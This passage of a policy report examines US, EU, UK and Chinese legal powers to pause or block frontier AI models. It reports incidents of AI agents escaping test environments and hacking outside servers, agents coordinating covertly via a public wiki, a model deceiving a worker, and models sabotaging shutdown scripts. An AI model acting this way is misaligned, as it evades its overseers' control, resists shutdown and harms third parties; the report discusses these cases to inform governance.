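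Public Citizen, on the left, and Americans for Prosperity, on the right, seldom agree, but both objected to the secrecy around the testing framework. They signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to publish it. The signatories accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage and could help the industry capture its overseers.

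Secrecy is also a problem for an international pause, because a Chinese developer cannot agree to stop on the same conditions as its American rivals if the NSA keeps the benchmark classified.

Voluntary oversight is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, and the 40 evaluations are good evidence of that, but it is a poor basis for a pause because each company needs to know that the others will stop even when they would rather not.

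### Whether the Accord's meetings could discuss pace

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. These meetings seem like a natural place to negotiate a slowdown. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on pacing.

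Trump's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus petrol to support prices, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this informal approval gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set out for obtaining immunity. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a comparable procedure today, but the Accord does not appear to have gone through it.

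The companies could fairly safely discuss how to test whether an agent can escape its controls, or what an auditor should check. Comparing the dates and sizes of their next training runs would be much riskier.

A shared stopping rule is the hard case because it is a safety standard that also limits development. The companies might agree, for example, that nobody should continue a training run after an agent has broken out of its test environment. Their legal position would be strongest if the rule were only a recommendation and each company decided separately whether to follow it. If they promised to report breaches to one another and stop together, the rule would look like the contractual pause that Felstead thinks might be illegal per se.

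Smaller developers could object too. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards association's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. A safety standard that six large companies write, and that only large companies can afford to meet, might provoke a similar suit.

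The companies' one lawful way to discuss a compulsory slowdown is to jointly ask Clayton's group to recommend a pacing law in its report, which the *Noerr* doctrine allows.

### Whether the president could order a pause under emergency law

Trump could change his mind and try to order a pause without Congress, but the president has no general power to take over an industry in a crisis. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

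The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, found nothing in the Defense Production Act or the president's emergency powers that clearly provides for stopping AI (*Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, 2024). The Institute for Law and AI's survey from the same year, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, identified several powers that could serve some of the functions of a licensing system.

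Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. According to the survey, the government could in theory reserve scarce AI chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order other developers to give priority to less dangerous work. Such an order could amount to a pause.

Critics of an earlier use of the Act objected that it was about production, not restriction. A partial counterexample dates from 1942, when the War Production Board used a similar wartime power to close gold mines it considered nonessential. The Supreme Court later held that the government owed the mines' owners no compensation. But the precedent fits badly, because the Board wanted the miners and machinery for metals that the war effort needed, while a president who halted training because a model was dangerous would not be freeing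 resources for anything.

The Act also restricts control over the general civilian distribution of a material unless it is scarce and essential to defence. AI chips might qualify, but the survey found that no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the related power to prioritise contracts so that more masks and ventilators would be made.

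**Reporting powers.** Section 705 of the same Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on the training, security and safety tests of powerful models. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A future president could help verify a pause by using Section 705 to make each company declare its large training runs. The president could use this power to expose a secret run but not to stop it.

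Title I and section 705 were due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress extended them, so a president could use either after that date only if an extension was in force.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring an emergency that originates in whole or substantial part abroad. The law is poorly suited to stopping a US company from training on its own chips in Texas. The July break-in would also be an awkward basis for declaring a foreign emergency, because it began inside OpenAI.

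The Act could be more useful for the parts of the running example that cross borders. With a valid emergency declaration, the president might forbid a US company from renting the foreign data centre where a rival suspects secret training. The survey also suggests requiring a safety evaluation before US developers sell subscriptions abroad.

That second idea would run into an exception for "information" and "informational materials", part of the Berman Amendments. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the Act's exceptions to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress then passed a separate law, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. A chatbot's answers are information in the ordinary sense, but it is unsettled whether the exception also covers model weights. Rented computing power looks more like a service and would be easier to restrict.

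The Supreme Court has since held, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), that this Act does not authorise tariffs. A ban on particular transactions has firmer support in the text, but the decision makes it riskier for a president to base an entire pause on the Act's general language.

The survey also considers section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the president to close certain devices that emit radio waves in a national emergency. A lawyer could argue that this includes data centre computers. But the section applies to devices suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, and the survey describes its use against AI as unlikely.

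Developers could also challenge any of these orders under the First Amendment. AEI quotes the technology scholar John Villasenor, who sees a good but untested argument that companies have a constitutional right to train models on lawfully obtained data.

A legally doubtful order could still sustain a pause for a while. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. If a president used Title I to impose the six-month halt, the three willing US companies could comply with much less fear of lawsuits from their subscribers. The fifth developer, if it is American, could ask a judge to suspend the order and might well win. The Chinese company could ignore the order while training in China.

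## Laws that can keep an AI model off the market in the European Union and China

The Chinese company in the example could ignore an order from the US president but would have to obey the Chinese government, and any of the companies that sells in Europe has to obey EU law. The European Union and China both have AI-specific rules that let officials keep a model from the public. These rules apply mainly when a model is released, whereas a pause would apply to the months of development before release.

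### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and are built into many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which includes hacking, biological and nuclear incidents and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

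Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission can change that number. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

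*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers book computing power long in advance, so the Commission should usually hear about a frontier model while it is still in training. But the developer does not need permission to carry on training after sending the notice.

Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

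- Test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that "may stem from the development" of the model, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission without undue delay.
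- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

Most of the relevant developers meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each developer judges this by its own criteria, much as it writes its own safety framework under California's SB 53.

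The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems but did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### From a first request to a recall

Suppose the model that one party releases during the six-month halt is on sale in Europe, and European officials suspect that agents running on it can get past their users' controls. The case could go as follows.

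1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that applies these rules, raises its concerns with the company informally. Such talks are its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.
2. The Commission formally requests documents under *Article 91* and sets a deadline. The company risks a fine if its answers are false or incomplete.
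3. If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office consults a board of member state representatives and has the model tested under *Article 92*, by its own staff or by independent experts.
4. The tests give rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The company may offer to add safeguards, and under *Article 93* the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.
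5. If the offer is inadequate, the Commission requests stronger safeguards, or asks the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal keeps the model from new customers, and a recall also takes it away from existing ones.
6. If the company refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its reply and can then fine it under *Article 101*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

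The testing power in the third step is unusually broad. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the company gives its employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing. Anthropic offered outside evaluators something similar in September, but on its own terms. A company that refuses the Commission's demands can be fined.

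The fifth step is weaker than it sounds, because Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal. A company that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $2 billion, but the fine is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, when Anthropic was much smaller. A fast-growing company might decide to pay the fine rather than withdraw its model, although continued refusal could presumably bring another fine.

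The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act.

A company could challenge that power in court. The Act calls for the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but the articles on those subjects do not mention interim measures. Legislators wrote the power to order interim measures directly into two other EU laws on technology companies, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The company could argue that the Commission gave itself the power in this case. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's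 availability, so the regulation only specifies when it may do so. No court appears to have ruled on this.

Even a successful recall would apply only to the EU market. The company could block users in the EU and keep selling the model in the United States and Asia. Blocking a region is easier than checking each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. If the company had published the model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, nobody could retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

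### Whether the Commission could stop training

The main obstacle is Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a plain reading, the Act therefore does not cover a training run.

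Other parts of the Act seem to imply the opposite. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows its model will cross the threshold, which may be months before release, and must address risks that arise from development. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission broadly treats a model's life cycle as starting with the first large pretraining run, and that the safety and cybersecurity duties apply throughout it.

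These provisions can be reconciled if the early duties are conditions for selling the model later. Under this reading, a developer that wants to release a model in Europe has to manage its risks from the start of training, and the European Commission can check afterwards whether it did. The duties don't apply if the developer never releases the model there. The Commission might not accept this narrow reading, but its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that they are not binding on developers and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

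Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest case, and the most important one for Amodei, who worries about models that help build their successors. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a product of its own, with an exception for purely internal uses. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that using a model for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service" can also bring it within the rules.

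The Commission could therefore argue that an unreleased model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe is essential to that chatbot. The company would answer that Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as first making it available on the EU market, and that the company hasn't supplied this model to anyone. The company probably has the better argument, because a preamble can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

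The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It would cover both the fifth developer in the example and the Chinese company if they sold there, though collecting a fine from a company with no European assets could be difficult. Developers can also avoid the rules by not releasing their models in the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a multimodal version of its Llama model there because of regulatory uncertainty, but it continued developing the model.

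| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? | Could the Commission stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model it will never release in the EU | Probably not | No |
| A company trains a model it plans to sell in the EU | Notification and risk duties apply early | Not the training, though it might block the release |
| A company gives a model already on the EU market more training | Yes | Perhaps, if it can justify a halt as a safety measure |
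| A company outside the EU uses an unreleased model internally | Disputed | Probably not |
| A foreign company sells a model in the EU | Yes | It can request withdrawal from the EU and fine a refusal |

The power in the third row gives the Commission its best chance of stopping any training. Article 93 does not list the safeguards the Commission may request, so it could ask a company to suspend further reinforcement learning on a model whose agents keep escaping. The company could comply and still start training a new model.

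### OpenAI's incidents and the definition of "serious"

In 2026 OpenAI's agents caused several incidents in which the limits of the Act mattered. Developers must report a "serious incident", which Article 3 defines by its results. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
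- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list does not include a break-in at another company's servers. The July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and, as far as is known, did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. But the agents obtained some private data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could rely on the third category. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

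Even if the attack was serious enough, OpenAI could say it happened during testing before release, which the Act excludes. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside one. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a Commission official argued that the Act can still apply if a model escapes and the effects reach the EU market. This rule is harder to find in the Act's text, but it is more sensible, since the people whose servers an agent attacks are no safer because its owner was running a test.

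Which model was involved might also matter. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 was already on the EU market, it would be harder for OpenAI to call that model's part in the attack pre-release testing. But nearly all the agents ran on the unreleased model.

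OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the incidents became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a report about activity on DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site to leave results and hints for one another. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits, and that some agents looked for security flaws in the site.

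OpenAI had reported the misuse of a wiki, but in September the Commission said that the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. If the law did not require a report on RubyGems, OpenAI was free to decide how much to tell the regulator.

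The code of practice partly fills this gap by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, which the Act's definition does not mention. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company unsure whether to report has less reason to stay silent.

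The gap could undermine the compulsory version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which relies on the regulator to tell rival developers about a failed test. The AI Office might never learn of a dangerous failure that hurt nobody. Even if it did, the Act's confidentiality rules would limit what it could tell them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, ABC Color reports. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations.

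According to Hardwareluxx's summary of that report, the Commission thought the two companies had not volunteered enough information. It wanted to know about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring of how their models are used. By then, Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies may answer the Commission anyway, since both have products to sell in Europe and little to gain from an early fight with the regulator. If they do, the Commission will get its information without a ruling on the Act's scope. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and issued no fine.

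### The UK institute that can test but not forbid

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government teams for testing frontier models, but no statute gives it power to demand a model, delay or stop a release, or fine a developer. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

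Developers give the institute access voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let it test models before release, despite a political agreement the previous November. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The Labour government promised in July 2024 to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but more than a year later it had not introduced a bill. If the institute found during the six-month halt that a newly released model was dangerous, it could warn ministers, the developer and the public. Ministers would then have to use another existing law or pass a new one.

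An institute without legal powers can agree with a developer to test a model at any stage, including one the company never intends to sell, and the developer can show it a problem without giving evidence to an enforcer. The EU's AI Office can require access, but only where the Act applies. A pause might use both, with the institute examining models in training and the AI Office acting on those that reach the market.

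### What a public AI service needs in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads their enforcement and issued them with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

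The measures cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its developer must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. Regulators apply this broadly enough to include almost any public chatbot. The developer sends the assessment results to the CAC's provincial office, which checks them and passes the file to the national office.

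Legally, this is a filing rather than a licence, but in practice a company waits for clearance before it launches. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when regulators cleared a first group of services. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process, according to the CAC.

The assessment mostly concerns a model's output. A technical standard from February 2024 listed 31 risks, many political or social, such as inciting subversion or expressing discrimination. Developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. A national standard has since replaced that document. A model could pass such tests and still be very good at breaking into computers. A government-backed safety framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control over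 AI, but it is not binding.

Once a service is running, the agencies can inspect it and make the provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. They can order the provider to suspend the service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious. When a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

Regulators can also act through intermediaries. Shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed permits.

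Chinese developers must report some incidents as well. In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026.

### What Chinese law says about training

The 2023 measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese company could therefore train a frontier model and use it to design the next one without ever needing a filing. Baidu, for example, upgraded Ernie in June 2023 while the public version was still waiting for clearance.

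As in Europe, some duties apply to training if a company plans to offer a public service. The measures require lawful sources of training data, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information. A regulator who found stolen data could delay the service, but these rules don't limit how capable a model may become.

A separate Chinese rule comes closer to a check before training. Since December 2023, ethics review measures from the science ministry and other agencies have required extra expert review of certain research, including the development of models that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. As worded, the rule could cover some frontier models. But the developer's own ethics committee conducts the first review, and the rule was written for scientific research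 in general, not for deciding when a training run has become too dangerous.

On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. These standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures leave out. The plans are not yet law, however, and earlier ones have slipped. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024, but no such law followed in those years.

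### Pressure without a published order

Chinese officials can influence companies in ways that no AI regulation describes. The evidence is often second-hand because officials seldom publish their instructions.

One case looks like a very small coordinated pause. During China's national university entrance exam in June 2025, four rival companies, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, disabled a popular feature that let their chatbots answer questions from photographs. They disabled it at the same hours and restored it afterwards. The companies told users in the apps that this was to keep the exam fair. It is unclear whether officials ordered this or the companies anticipated what officials wanted.

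Other cases concern training hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips. Technical problems delayed the model and led DeepSeek to return to Nvidia's chips for training. A month later, the newspaper reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, officials have already affected how and when Chinese companies train models, without using a law about training.

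The state also has a role inside some companies. In 2021 a fund with ties to the CAC bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Chinese company law requires businesses to provide the necessary conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate.

Companies sometimes resist informal advice. In 2021 the CAC reportedly suggested that the ride-hailing company Didi delay its share sale in New York, but Didi went ahead. Within days the CAC had opened a formal cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. The CAC's advice was informal, but it punished Didi under published laws, and other companies will have noticed how quickly it acted.

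These cases make it likely that Beijing could stop a frontier training run because a model was dangerous, though none shows it doing so. Whether it would want to is a political question, and the Chinese state press was hostile to Amodei's proposal.

### Comparing the two regimes

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No approval needed in advance; the Commission can act against a model afterwards, or block it in an emergency | Most public chatbots need an assessment and a filing first; regulators can suspend them later |
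| Training | Notification and risk duties for models headed for the EU market; no clear power to halt a run | Data rules and some ethics review; no clear power to halt a run, but strong informal influence |
| Use inside a company | Disputed for models with systemic risk | Outside the 2023 measures |
| Reach abroad | Foreign developers that sell in the EU | Foreign services offered in mainland China |
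| Main concern | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | Content and social stability |

China could impose a pause on new releases more easily than the EU could. The CAC could leave filings unanswered for six months, whereas the Commission would need evidence about each model and have to give its developer a hearing. But the Commission has rules aimed at the dangers that worry supporters of a pause, and a company can challenge its decisions in an independent court.

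The 2023 measures also do not clearly stop a Chinese developer from selling a model in Brazil or publishing its weights for foreigners to download, because the measures protect the public in mainland China. Beijing might use export controls instead. In 2020, it added some AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

If the European Union and China both kept new frontier models off their markets during the six-month halt, American developers would lose some European revenue but almost none from China. They could still sell in the United States, and the fifth developer could keep training models to release once the bans ended. Losing European customers might persuade some companies to slow down, but not one that mainly wanted a better model for its own research.

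In the fifth month, the Chinese company announces that it will resume training. The Commission could do little except warn that it will examine the next model before Europeans can rely on it. Beijing could probably stop the company with a private instruction, even though its AI laws contain little about training. But the American parties would have no published order to read and no independent court to confirm that it was still in force. They would have to inspect the company's data centres, which would require Beijing's permission.

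## Proposals for a dedicated US authority

As of early December 2026, no federal official had clear power to stop a US company from training a model on its own computers. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would create a cabinet department with this power. Several other proposals would create a regulator with narrower powers.

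### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The bill contains two bans and a pause, and each applies to a different set of systems.

| Rule | Systems covered | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | When Congress repeals it |
| Ban on "precursors" | Any system with at least one of six listed traits | When Congress repeals it |
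| Pause on advanced AI | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | When a new department is fully staffed and has issued safety rules |

The sponsors narrowed the first ban before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 3 September summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which some models already on sale arguably do. By 23 September the definition required AI to exceed people across most domains, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors' press release as reprinted by Orlando Advocate.

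The precursor ban matters more to today's developers. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with such a characteristic, even inside a company.

The House bill's pause would use the EU's compute threshold, a tenth of California's, so it would cover many models well behind the frontier. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these models during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. They could presumably keep selling existing models, but they could not retrain one to repair a flaw. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 in June with a separate classifier,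 and it is unclear whether such a fix would count as modifying the model.

A president who opposed the pause would have a reason to set up the regulator, because that would be the only way the president could end the pause. But senators could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a board of scientific advisers. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect, change or disable a dangerous one. The department would therefore have power over training, internal use and release, and the access needed to check all three.

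Company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could individuals with no company behind them. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the government could also dissolve a company and seize its assets. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

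To address development in other countries, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls.

In early December, the Senate version (S. 5493) was still in the Commerce Committee and the House version (H.R. 10538) was still in the Oversight Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Democrats then won both chambers in November's midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House sponsors, wants the pause and the ban to be the party's top priority on the first day of the new Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends.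 President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### Whether the bill would criminalise existing AI

Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies build today. The sponsors' press release supports this argument, since it says current models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are on the list of precursors. The table compares the traits, as press accounts describe them, with what models have already done.

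| Precursor trait | Evidence from existing models |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Strong, though "automating" is open to interpretation |
| Carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks | OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Deceiving humans | In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a captcha for it |
| Evading shutdown commands | In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a safety group, some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script |
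| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Uncertain; Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule this out |
| Modifying its own functions | Depends on whether "functions" includes the software around the model |

The first trait is open to some argument. A model can meet it either by automating research or by helping to "greatly accelerate" it. A defender of the bill could say that automating research means doing all of it, and no model would qualify on that reading. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that in August AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. On acceleration, Schlangen cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research.

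Schlangen is right, because a system needs only one trait to be illegal, and the cyberattack trait is enough. The ban on possession could even apply to a hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model that is good at hacking.

The sponsors might answer that they intend to cover existing systems. They want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be allowed to repair a model instead of destroying it. Hacking ability would be difficult to remove, since a model that can find and fix security holes can usually exploit them too.

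Vague wording is also a problem in a law that carries prison sentences. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down longer sentences for crimes that carried "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not tell which crimes qualified. An engineer would have similar trouble deciding which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence. Congress could avoid much of this problem by having the department test a system and issue an order, and by making it a crime to defy the order.

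Critics disagree about how much of the bill to keep. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed any ban on advances in AI, arguing in a 3 September statement that better models could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). Casar responded to such concerns by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported an AI agency and thought a temporary pause of several years might be necessary, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. The sponsors' change to the definition does not address that objection.

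In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, and hoped for some Republican votes. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill. That bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it, so a skinny bill that copied the first precursor trait would raise the same dispute over what that trait covers.

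### Narrower designs

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed mandatory testing of models above a compute threshold. A government agency or a licensed private evaluator would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers.

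Blocking a release does little about the fourth danger, which arises inside the company. The aviation system he took as his model is stricter. A US manufacturer can build a prototype aircraft without the Federal Aviation Administration's approval, but it needs a certificate to test-fly one. The AI equivalent would be permission to use a new model internally. In November, Amodei called for a law that could also stop training and internal use.

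Aviation also has a procedure for lifting a ban. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. It cleared the plane to fly 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the flight control software and the FAA had set new pilot training requirements. A company that loses an FAA certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, and then to a federal court. A similar right of appeal would provide some of the protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions that Amodei asked for.

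ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposed a stricter regulator in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. Developers would need a licence before a large training run and further approval before extending a model's abilities. Large data centres would need licences too, so the regulator could catch a developer that had not applied.

ControlAI wants the regulator to be independent of politicians, which is hard to guarantee in the United States. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of a consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. Members of commissions have traditionally had more protection, but in 2025 the Court let President Trump remove some of them while their lawsuits continued. Published test results and fixed deadlines may protect the regulator's decisions better than job security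 for its leaders would.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has backed a much smaller step. In October 2024, the group and a technology trade association led more than 60 organisations in asking Congress to permanently establish the government's AI testing institute, now CAISI, in law. That would make testing harder for a president to abolish, but would not give the institute power to halt AI development. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a 2026 House discussion draft that also covers CAISI and defines a category of independent verification organisations.

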